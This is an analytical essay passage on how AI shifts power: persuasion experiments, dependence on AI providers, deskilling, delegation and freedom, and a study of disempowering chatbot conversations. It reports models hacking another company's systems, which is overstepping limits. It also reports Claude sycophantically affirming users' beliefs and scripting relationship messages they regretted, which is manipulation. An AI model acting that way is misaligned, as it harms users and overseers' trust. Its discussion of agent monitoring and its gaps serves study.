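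This answer is most convincing when a system does something its owner did not want. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (September 2026) that OpenAI had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It would be odd to describe the hack as OpenAI exercising power over Hugging Face.

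But a machine can have a large effect on decisions without having power over them. Suppose the panel's adviser chooses its recommendations by tossing a coin. Its recommendation still wins 99 per cent of the time, because the residents still follow it. But the coin fails Abizadeh's test for power, since it doesn't favour any outcome. So before saying that the adviser holds the power the residents lost, we need evidence that it pursues some outcome and would change its recommendations to achieve it.

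Another answer comes from Shariff (2026), who argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that when organisations use AI agents, power moves to the people who control the agents' objectives and permissions. He starts from the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between having the formal right to give a command and being likely to be obeyed. He also proposes a score for the gap between the authority an organisation documents and the authority people exercise in practice. To estimate it, an auditor would compare decision records with the official rules, map who influences whom, and interview staff. A separate audit would examine who controls the agent's design. This would be useful for the panel, whose documents would name five residents as the decision-makers. But Shariff, an independent researcher, has not yet tested the method and presents it as a research agenda.

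Several people may configure the same system. One company trains the model, another uses it to build software for councils, and a finance officer writes the instructions for this town. They may not know how their choices will affect the rates. This matters because Dowding defines social power as the ability to change other people's incentives *deliberately*. If the software company never thinks about the town, it exercises no social power over the rates, however strongly its product affects them. It still has social power, though, if it could knowingly alter a recommendation and so change what the councillors have reason to do.

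The remaining answer is that nobody holds the lost power. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that humans can lose control without AI gaining any, because disruption by AI may be enough. On their account, people who want to stay in control must be able to do four things:

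- set goals and change them;
- keep finding out what is happening, decide what to do about it, and act;
- cope with whatever gets in their way;
- keep the goals of the parts of their system from conflicting too much.

The residents could fail at the second of these even if nobody took anything from them. If councillors stop checking whether higher rates are closing workshops, they have no reason to correct a bad recommendation.

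Assessors can easily conclude too soon that nobody is in control. Chin and colleagues themselves say that control is relative, so one group may have lost it while another still has it. A vendor accused of running a town's finances would also have a strong reason to say that nobody runs them.

Suppose the software recommends raising the rates by 5 per cent. One way to find out who has power over that recommendation is to ask who could have deliberately changed it to 3 per cent in time for the vote. If the finance officer could have done so by rewriting an instruction, the officer has some of the power, and the vendor may have some too. If people did rewrite the instruction but the system found ways to bring the rates back to 5 per cent, that would be evidence that the system itself had power. If nobody knew how to change the recommendation, and the system had no aim that the 5 per cent served,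 it makes sense to say that the residents lost power and nobody gained it.

In the Polish case, the job centres' program had no goals of its own. The ministry decided how profiling worked and which kinds of help came with each profile, so most of the discretion that local staff lost probably went to the ministry.

### Persuading the people who decide

AI can also influence a decision by persuading the people who make it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with an audience of 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted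 with an AI about a non-political topic, so the results, like Dahl's subtraction, measure the difference the persuader made.

Randomly chosen members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. The debaters had picked the issues, had prepared for about eight hours each, and could win up to £1,000.

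Most of AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching, and it made an average of about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

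The defence of following advice depends on people being able to tell good advice from bad, and evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues weakens it. They found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones.

When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers by 6.6 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

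The experiments don't show that AI has changed the result of any vote. The participants were paid to hold long text conversations with strangers, whereas many voters would close the window after one message. People may also trust a neighbour more than a debater or a chatbot. But someone who talks to an AI model every day may be exposed to its influence many times, and the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

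It is also unclear who would gain from the influence. In these experiments, the researchers wrote the AI's instructions, so the AI was persuading people on the researchers' behalf. Outside the laboratory, Hackenburg and colleagues think the gains could go to rich campaigns, or to small charities that could never afford skilled canvassers. They also say that even if both sides of a dispute have equal access to the same model, its supplier can help one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

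### Research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published some evidence about who directs work inside the company: an index of how much of its AI research and development its own model, Claude, performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company found that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, on which 0 means no AI involvement and 5 means full autonomy. "Leads" is level 4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. AI was at least collaborating (level 3 or above) on more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of the work was at level 5.

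A large change in six months is worth taking seriously, but it is a change in who does the work. When an architect designs most of a building, her client may still make every decision that matters to him, or he may approve each drawing unread and decide very little. Anthropic's 26 per cent is compatible with either kind of supervision. To tell them apart, we would need to know how often staff reject what Claude proposes, whether their reasons are good, and who chooses the research questions.

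Anthropic's monitoring figures provide a little evidence on this. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were running at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a human. So people outside the immediate task directly examined very few of the agents' decisions, though they had presumably set the rules that the monitors applied. The low blocking rate, like the low rate of changed profiles in Poland, could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed things.

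The index is also a self-report. Anthropic compiled it from internal records, including Slack messages, and has acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. It has an interest in showing that Claude is capable, and perhaps also that people remain in charge. According to Ghaffary, the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which might let them check figures like these.

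METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since done an outside review of a related question. It estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. He also accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder for others to check.

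METR's estimate supports the claim that AI is contributing a good deal to the research, but we can't infer from speed who decides what to research. The public had no vote on Anthropic's research before Claude led any of it. If decisions have moved from the company's staff to Claude, the staff have lost some control, but the workshop owner still has no say in those decisions.

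## Measuring dependence on AI providers

The workshop owner has no say in how AI companies run their research, but much of what she can now do depends on one company's service. That company could raise its price, change its terms or stop serving her. Its power over her depends on how much she needs the service and what she could use instead.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a general theory on this idea. Emerson, an American sociologist, objected to studies that ranked the members of a community by how powerful they were, because the same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. He thought that power belongs to a relation between two parties and comes from what one needs of the other. In his theory, B's dependence on A

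- rises with how much B cares about goals that A helps B to reach, and
- falls with how easily B can reach those goals elsewhere, allowing for what the alternatives cost.

He then set A's power over B equal to B's dependence on A:

*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A)

He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, so A can have power without ever making a demand. He left exactly how the two parts of dependence combine as a question for research.

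Likewise, B has power over A to the extent that A depends on B. Emerson called the difference between A's power over B and B's power over A A's *power advantage*. If the two powers are equal, neither side has an advantage, but two people who need each other badly can still have a lot of power over each other. The workshop owner depends on her AI provider much more than it depends on her, because losing her would barely affect the company.

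One of Emerson's examples shows how a relationship can become unequal without either party doing anything to the other. A boy and a girl have only each other to play with, and they take turns choosing the game. Then a third child moves in nearby and befriends the girl. She now needs the boy less, and Emerson predicted that she would gradually come to dominate him, even if neither of them understood why. Similarly, an AI provider that signs a few very large customers may need its small ones less, even if their contracts stay the same.

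### What a user would lose by leaving

A simple formula can stand in for the one Emerson left open. Let *V* be what a user achieves with her present provider, *R* what she would achieve with the best rival, and *U* what she would achieve unaided. The provider's leverage over her is what she would lose if it stopped serving her:

*L* = *V* − max(*R*, *U*)

Suppose the owner achieves 10 with her provider, 7 with the next best and 4 unaided. Her provider's leverage is 10 − 7 = 3. It could raise prices or worsen its terms enough to leave her up to 3 worse off before she would do better to switch.

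Now suppose the rival closes, and the owner is so out of practice that she could achieve only 2 unaided. The leverage rises to 10 − 2 = 8, but her own capability stays at 10, so someone who measured only her output would see no change.

The closure alone would have raised the leverage to 6, and her lost skill accounts for the other 2. But if she had lost that skill while the rival was still open, the leverage would have stayed at 3, because she would have switched providers instead of working alone. An assessor should therefore measure what people can do unaided even when they have good alternatives, because lost skill can add to a provider's leverage once those alternatives disappear.

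Emerson's point about the cost of alternatives also applies here. If having to move the owner's records and relearn the software would lower the rival's value to her by 2, to 5, the provider's leverage is 5 from the start.

Leverage is an upper limit on what a provider could take from a user, and the provider may be unable to reach it. Suppose a provider has 100 users, with leverage of 3 over 80 of them and 8 over the other 20. If it has to charge everyone the same price, raising that price by 3 brings in an extra 300, while raising it by 8 drives away the 80 and brings in only 160 more from the rest. The users who could leave more easily therefore protect the others. This protection disappears if the provider can tell the two groups apart and charge them different prices.

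### Four ways to restore the balance

Emerson distinguished two ways people respond to an unbalanced relation. One is *cost reduction*, in which the weaker party comes to mind the stronger party's demands less. If the owner gradually stops minding that her provider stores her furniture designs, she feels better, but the provider has as much leverage as before and could make a new demand tomorrow. The other is a *balancing operation*, which changes the dependence itself and can take four forms in his theory.

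| Emerson's operation | What changes | A counterpart for users of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The weaker party wants less of what the stronger one supplies | The owner goes back to a standard contract and stops paying for tailored ones |
| Extending the network | The weaker party finds other sources | She keeps a second provider, or an open model on her own computer |
| Giving status | The stronger party comes to want more of what the weaker one supplies | She offers useful feedback or lets the provider advertise her as a customer |
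| Forming a coalition | The stronger party loses its alternatives to the weaker one | Two hundred small firms negotiate one contract and threaten to leave together |

Withdrawal makes the owner independent, but she loses some capability. Giving the provider status probably won't help her much, because her feedback is one message among a great many. It may work for a large company whose use of a model attracts other customers.

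Extending the network and forming a coalition are more promising. Emerson distinguished them because two weak parties who know each other form a coalition only when they act as a single party in dealing with the strong one. An owner can find a second provider by herself, and shared protocols that let AI agents work with many services may make that easier, depending on who governs the protocols. A coalition has to overcome the collective action problem that the bank's customers faced when each waited for the others to threaten to leave.

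### Whether users have somewhere else to go

To estimate *R*, people often start with market shares, and many of the available figures come from investors. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, found that in mid-2025 Anthropic had 32 per cent of businesses' use of large language models, OpenAI 25 per cent and Google 20 per cent, for a combined 77 per cent. According to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025), Menlo surveyed 150 technical decision-makers and has invested substantially in Anthropic, the company it ranked first. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by the venture capital firm a16z, ranks OpenAI first, with about 56 per cent of large companies' spending. Menlo measured usage and a16z measured spending, so they could both be right.

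Market shares are a poor guide to dependence because they show which providers customers chose, not which others they could have used. A firm with 90 per cent of the customers has little leverage if a rival is nearly as good and easy to move to. A more useful measure is whether customers already use several providers. In a panel of about 1,000 companies that a16z cites, around 85 per cent used OpenAI and nearly 55 per cent used Anthropic. Those shares add up to about 140 per cent, so at least roughly 40 per cent of the companies must have used both.

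Customers' choices can also shift quickly. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reported data from Ramp, a business payments company, on firms buying AI tools for the first time. In March 2026 Anthropic received over 73 per cent of their spending, though it had split the market evenly with OpenAI ten weeks earlier. This is good evidence that new buyers have a real choice, but weaker evidence that the same is true of firms that have spent two years building their software around one company's model.

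Open models, which people can download and run themselves, are a different sort of alternative because a provider can't easily take them back. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far they lag behind the best closed models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than that of the closed model it was catching up with.

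Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. It also notes that the leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyses 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. It adds that the private figure could be too high if the companies that hosted the open models for testing ran them badly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

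An evaluator still has to convert a lag in months into a loss for a particular user. A model that is eight months behind may handle the owner's supply contracts just as well, and then *R* is almost as high as *V*. In a dispute with a company that has the newest model, she could lose a good deal because of the same lag. The best open models may also need more computing power than she has in the workshop, and if she rents it, she depends on a new supplier.

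Suppliers of alternatives can be dependent too. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that the open-model start-up Reflection agreed to pay SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI arm, $150 million a month for computing power through 2029. After the first three months, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI also develops its own models, so Reflection relies on a competitor. If SpaceXAI ended the deal, people could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but Reflection might be unable to train better ones.

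### OpenAI, Cursor and the developers in between

A 2026 dispute gives some idea of what happens when a provider tries to withdraw. On 14 August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models in the meantime. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before.

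OpenAI acknowledged that the people most affected would be developers who relied on its models in Cursor. They had not caused the dispute and had no part in settling it, but they did have alternatives. Reuters' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) reports that within hours an Anthropic co-founder announced that the company planned to provide more computing power for its Claude models in Cursor. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly at standard prices. Given these alternatives, *R* was probably close to *V* for many developers.

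OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December it announced an agreement to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build. The agreement also covers OpenAI's newest models and strengthens protections on how people can use the models and their outputs. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) noted that neither company had disclosed the financial terms.

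OpenAI didn't explain its change of mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue from a popular coding tool before going public, and that SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product that had cost it $60 billion. If these guesses are right, each company depended on the other, and we would expect a compromise under Emerson's theory. The workshop owner couldn't count on a compromise, because her provider would lose only one subscription by closing her account, and she would have no contract guaranteeing eleven weeks' notice.

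### What people can still do unaided

The remaining term, *U*, is the hardest to observe, because people who have an AI model seldom work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that had started using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors there still did some colonoscopies without AI, which gave the researchers an unusual chance to compare unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

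Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648, a fall of about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the result. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier in the later period. The study gives good reason to suspect that unaided skill can fall within months, but it does not prove that AI caused the fall.

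People may also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, and the others 67 per cent. The AI group finished the programming tasks only slightly sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

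Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, but the quiz came straight after the tasks, and people who keep using a library for months might catch up. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than those who had it write the code for them, though the first group may simply have been keener to learn.

A user can sometimes protect *U* by accepting a little less help. One commenter on the LessWrong analysis had access to a leading closed model but sometimes chose a small open one, especially when he wanted to keep understanding his code. The weaker model still did much of the boring work, but he had to supervise it closely.

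Neither study shows that people are worse off overall. If the programmers always have an assistant, a lower quiz score may matter little, just as most people lose nothing by being unable to do long division. But they have less skill of their own to rely on if the assistant becomes unavailable or too expensive.

### A capability held at another's pleasure

Suppose the owner's provider has leverage of 8 but never uses it, keeping its prices low and its terms fair. She still seems to have a complaint under Pettit's argument about the slave with a kind master, because she can draft contracts and write software only as long as the company is willing to let her.

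Pettit gives a good reason to take dependence seriously even when the risk of interference is low. If the chance of losing the service in a given year is 1 per cent, the expected loss is only 0.08. But if such unlikely interference did not matter, people could free themselves by ingratiating themselves with the powerful, since flattery makes interference less likely. For example, the owner might decide not to criticise her provider in a trade magazine, in case it closed her account. Her access would be safer, but it would be odd to call her more independent.

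An obvious objection is that all specialisation creates dependence. The owner already relies on other people to fell her oak, generate her electricity and remove her appendix. If she did all this herself, she would be much poorer and would probably die. Chin and colleagues mention a farmer who can't cook and so goes hungry despite a great harvest, but in practice he can sell his crop and buy dinner. They also argue that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. For example, an owner who can no longer draft a penalty clause may still decide which customers to take on and what to build.

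This objection defeats any argument that people should avoid dependence altogether. But the owner's dependence on a timber merchant differs from what her dependence on an AI provider could become. In Emerson's terms, she wants the oak just as much as she wants the AI model, but she can buy oak from another merchant if this one refuses to serve her. Having him deliver the wood also hasn't made her forget how to plane a board.

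Dependence is also less worrying when rules limit what the supplier may do. The owner may have no practical alternative to her water company, which gives it enormous leverage. But the company can use very little of that leverage if a regulator caps its prices and forbids it to cut off a household at will. Pettit objects to power that its holder can use as it pleases, so these protections answer part of his objection even though the owner needs the water as much as ever. A right to notice, a right to take her records elsewhere and a duty on the provider to give reasons would offer similar protection for an AI account.

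Some features of AI could make dependence on it worse than dependence on most other services. A provider may learn enough from a user's conversations to tell whether she could manage without it, and charge her more if she couldn't. She may also use the same model for so many tasks that losing it would disrupt her contracts, her bookkeeping and her appeal to the bank all at once. And she might need the model to challenge the provider itself. Someone in a dispute with her water company can still write a letter, but a user who has relied on AI for all her letters may struggle to write one after the provider closes her account.

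## Delegation to AI: getting what one would choose without choosing

Someone who has AI write all her letters hands over choices as well as work. She may lose little if each letter comes out as she would have wanted. In that case she keeps what the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen called *effective freedom*, which means getting what one would choose, no matter who controls the process. She gives up *freedom as control*, which means making the choice oneself.

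### Freedom without the controls

Sen developed the distinction in *Liberty as Control* (1982), in his Dewey Lectures, *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), and in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992). One of his examples is a proofreader who corrects a book as its author would wish. The author doesn't decide where each comma goes, but he gets the book he would have chosen. Another is public action that removes a disease such as malaria. Nobody would choose to have the disease, so removing it lets people live more as they would like, even if they did nothing to bring this about.

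The distinction grew out of social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Sen had assumed that a liberal society should let people be "decisive" about some matters in their own lives, and other theorists asked what that meant. Pettit (2001) explains in *Capability and Freedom* that it could mean that a person makes the choice herself or, in a weaker sense, that what she would have chosen determines what happens.

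Sen preferred the weaker reading, and gave the example of an unconscious patient. Her doctors know that she would refuse a certain treatment, so they withhold it, although they think this lowers her chance of recovery. She chooses nothing, but Sen thought the doctors had served her liberty. If freedom depended only on who makes the choice, she would be equally free whether the doctors followed her wishes or ignored them.

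Sen also had a practical reason. Nobody in a modern society can personally control everything that affects her life. Police officers who prevent street crime serve the liberty of a woman who doesn't want to be mugged, even though she isn't the one exercising control. In an address published by The New York Review of Books, Sen described individual freedom as "an integral product of social arrangements".

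If Sen is right, people can delegate a lot to AI without becoming less free in this sense, but it matters why they get what they would have chosen.

### Luck and favour

Suppose a government drains a marsh to build an airport, and malaria disappears from the villages nearby. The villagers have what they would have chosen, but the government would have drained the marsh whatever they wanted. According to Pettit, *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (Cohen 1994) accused Sen of finding freedom in cases like this, where a benefit happens to match people's wishes.

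Pettit agrees that a person must get what she prefers *because* she prefers it, not by luck. He thinks Sen's police example can pass this test if the police prevent street crime because citizens in general want them to, and would be forced to change if they stopped responding to citizens' wishes. No single citizen directs the police, and one who happened to like street crime would not get it. Pettit claims only that citizens as a group have something close to indirect freedom, at a modest level. An AI model's default settings could give its users the same modest freedom if the company changed any defaults that most users disliked.

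People can also get what they prefer without giving any instructions. Pettit calls this *virtual* control and develops the idea further in *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen*. Someone with virtual control leaves an arrangement alone as long as it gives her what she wants, and steps in if it stops. An author has virtual control over the commas in his book if he would notice bad corrections and complain.

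Pettit then adds that a person's freedom must not depend on anyone's favour, a condition Sen had not stated. He imagines an oil-rich potentate who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his fortune on his poor subjects. The potentate pays for food, good teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment in foreign hospitals, and anyone may refuse them. His subjects get what they prefer because they prefer it, and he may well go on being generous for years, but nothing binds him to continue. Pettit concludes that the subjects have good prospects but lack the freedom that Sen cares about. A company that gives away an excellent AI agent resembles the potentate in some ways.

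Pettit presented his argument as a defence of Sen. Sen (2001), in *Reply*, wrote that the contributors to the symposium had powerfully defended him in some respects and "engagingly challenged" him in others. In answer to Pettit, he compared three situations of a disabled woman, which Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, sets out:

1. Nobody helps her, so she cannot leave her house.
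2. Volunteers always help her out of goodwill, so she can go out whenever she wants.
3. She has well-paid servants who must obey her, so she can go out whenever she wants.

In Pettit's view, she is free to go out only in the third situation. Sen replied that Pettit was overlooking the large difference between being stuck at home and having reliable volunteers. He thought freedom had several aspects and that Pettit focused on only one.

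Sen's reply is convincing but incomplete. A theory that puts the housebound woman and the woman with volunteers in the same category ignores whether each can leave the house, which is probably what the housebound woman would care about most. But the woman with volunteers also has reason to envy the woman with servants, and measuring where each can go would not show why. Qizilbash suggests that Sen could explain this in his own terms if relying on goodwill damages her self-respect, since people also value being able to respect themselves. An assessor can record both what a person is able to get and whose goodwill it depends on.

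A paid AI agent doesn't fit neatly into any of the three situations. The workshop owner's agent resembles a servant in that she pays for it and it follows her instructions, but its provider can change how it behaves overnight without asking her.

### Three questions about a delegated task

The dispute between Sen and his critics suggests three questions to ask when someone hands a task to AI:

1. Would the result change if her wishes changed?
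2. Can she find out what the AI did, correct it, and take the task back?
3. Did the AI form the wishes it now serves?

Counting satisfied customers doesn't answer the question about changed wishes. Suppose that 80 of a travel agent's 100 customers want to fly and 20 want to go by train. An AI agent that books flights for everybody will satisfy 80 of them, but none of them has any influence over how they travel. A better measure is how much a customer's wish changes the chance of getting a flight:

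*r* = *P*(flight | wants to fly) − *P*(flight | wants the train)

For the agent that always books flights, *r* = 1 − 1 = 0. For one that gives every customer a 90 per cent chance of getting what they want, *r* = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This works like Dahl's measure of power-over, except that it compares what happens under two different wishes instead of what happens with and without somebody's action. An auditor could estimate *r* by sending an agent pairs of requests that differ only in what the customer wants.

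A person's wish for the case at hand is the one that counts. Pettit notes that someone's preference may change when other people have a stake. The workshop owner may always take the first train when she travels alone, but let her father decide when he comes too. An agent that had learned from a hundred solo trips would predict her wishes badly for a trip with him.

Virtual control depends on finding out what the helper has done and correcting it if necessary. If the author never reads the printed book, the proofreader could insert whatever he liked. Being able to take a task back also gives her some protection against depending on the helper's favour, but only if she can do it herself or find another helper. One might object that she wouldn't need to take it back from an agent that guaranteed good results. Pettit considers a similar suggestion, that people need only an assurance of living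 well and not the option of refusing. He replies that anyone who can stop people opting out can presumably also stop them opting in, so they would still have to keep that person's goodwill.

The hardest question to answer is where a person's wishes come from. Pettit argues, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that a prisoner doesn't become free by learning to want to stay in prison. An AI agent could similarly satisfy its user by changing her wishes to match what it offers. Qizilbash discusses Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, who can do almost anything she likes because her husband allows it. Near the end, she tells him that he arranged everything to suit his own tastes, and that she came to share them or pretended to.

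But all advice changes what people want, and a friend who persuades someone to visit Lisbon hasn't made her less free. One way to judge whether influence has made her less free is to ask whether she would keep the wish if she knew how she got it. She would probably still want to see Lisbon, but she might no longer want a particular hotel if she learned that the agent had left out all the cheaper ones.

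### Booking a trip

Suppose the workshop owner asks an AI agent to book a trip to a furniture fair in Milan. She gives it a budget and asks for a hotel within walking distance of the fair. If she had asked to stay by the station instead, the agent would have found her a room there. She can read the itinerary before she pays, change it if the booking allows, and book the next trip herself. She also wanted to go to the fair before she used the agent. Her case is very close to Sen's proofreader example, and it would be odd to complain that she had lost control over her travel.

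Small changes could alter that verdict. If the agent's provider earned commission from one hotel chain, the agent might recommend that chain to everyone who asked for "somewhere quiet". Her stated wish would then affect the result less than she thought. She could not easily tell this from the itinerary, because the hotel it listed would be pleasant. After five such trips she might ask for the chain by name, and the agent would then be serving a wish it had helped to create.

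### Ending a relationship

Now suppose that her son wants to leave his girlfriend and asks an AI model to write the message. The model can make it warmer, colder, shorter or more final as he asks, so the text responds to his wishes at least as well as the hotel booking did to his mother's. He can also read it before he sends it. But he can't cancel it once it's sent, so he has to notice anything that isn't true to him before then.

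His wish to leave his girlfriend may be less clearly his own than his mother's wish to visit Milan is hers. If he has spent the evening describing quarrels to the model, and it has told him that she is manipulative and that he deserves better, the model may have helped form the decision it is now carrying out. It has only his account of her, whereas a friend who said the same things might have met her.

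Most people don't mind whether they book a trip's hotels themselves, but he may want to write to his girlfriend in his own words. If so, the model can't give him what he would choose, however good its draft is, because part of what he wants is to have written the message himself. For wishes like this, effective freedom requires freedom as control.

Some people may still have good reason to ask for help with such a message. Someone who is afraid of her partner may care far more that the message is calm and safe than that she wrote it herself, in which case she would be getting what she would choose.

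### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and two colleagues looked for signs of harmful delegation in how people use Claude. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and their colleagues were at the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI model might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might instead pressure her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but have the model write a public comment that doesn't express her view.

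Unlike most theorists' accounts of power, this definition doesn't cover what someone is able to bring about. A prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is situationally empowered, and so is the workshop owner if she understands that her council will ignore her. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment either, unless the person needed it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. The definition is closer to a test of whether a person's wishes are her own and whether her actions express them.

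The researchers took 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they used Clio, a tool that has AI models classify conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three kinds of *potential*:

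- *reality distortion*, where the conversation could give the user false beliefs;
- *value judgment distortion*, where the user hands moral judgments to the AI;
- *action distortion*, where the user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values.

The researchers measured the potential for disempowerment because a transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are. As a comparison, they use a patient whose doctor controls her access to medicine and much of what she knows about her illness. This control gives the doctor a lot of potential to disempower her, but whether he does depends on whether he acts in what she considers her interests.

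In some conversations, the model also found signs that the potential had become real, such as a user who expressed regret or had acted on a false belief. The table gives the rates. The middle column is estimated from the number of conversations the researchers grouped for closer study, assuming that these were all the moderate and severe cases in the sample.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential (estimate) | Signs that it had happened |
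|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.5% | None found |
| Action | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind varied by subject. It was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture. For software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use, it was below 1 per cent.

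The summaries include cases much like the son's. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before replying. In other cases, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without helping users work out what they themselves wanted. In about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it immediately; the summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me". Users usually took an active part by asking for the scripts and verdicts. In cases of reality distortion, Claude more often agreed too readily with what users already believed than invented something false.

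Sharma and colleagues also looked at four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it to get through the day, and being vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Both the potential for disempowerment and signs of actual disempowerment were generally more common where these conditions were more severe. This doesn't prove that the conditions raise the risk, though it fits that idea, because people in a crisis may simply bring more personal decisions to Claude.

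Several features of the study make the exact rates uncertain. The small model missed just over 10 per cent of the relevant conversations. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" rating for a case that a person called "severe" would count as within one level. The sample covers one company's product for one week, and users of other chatbots may behave differently.

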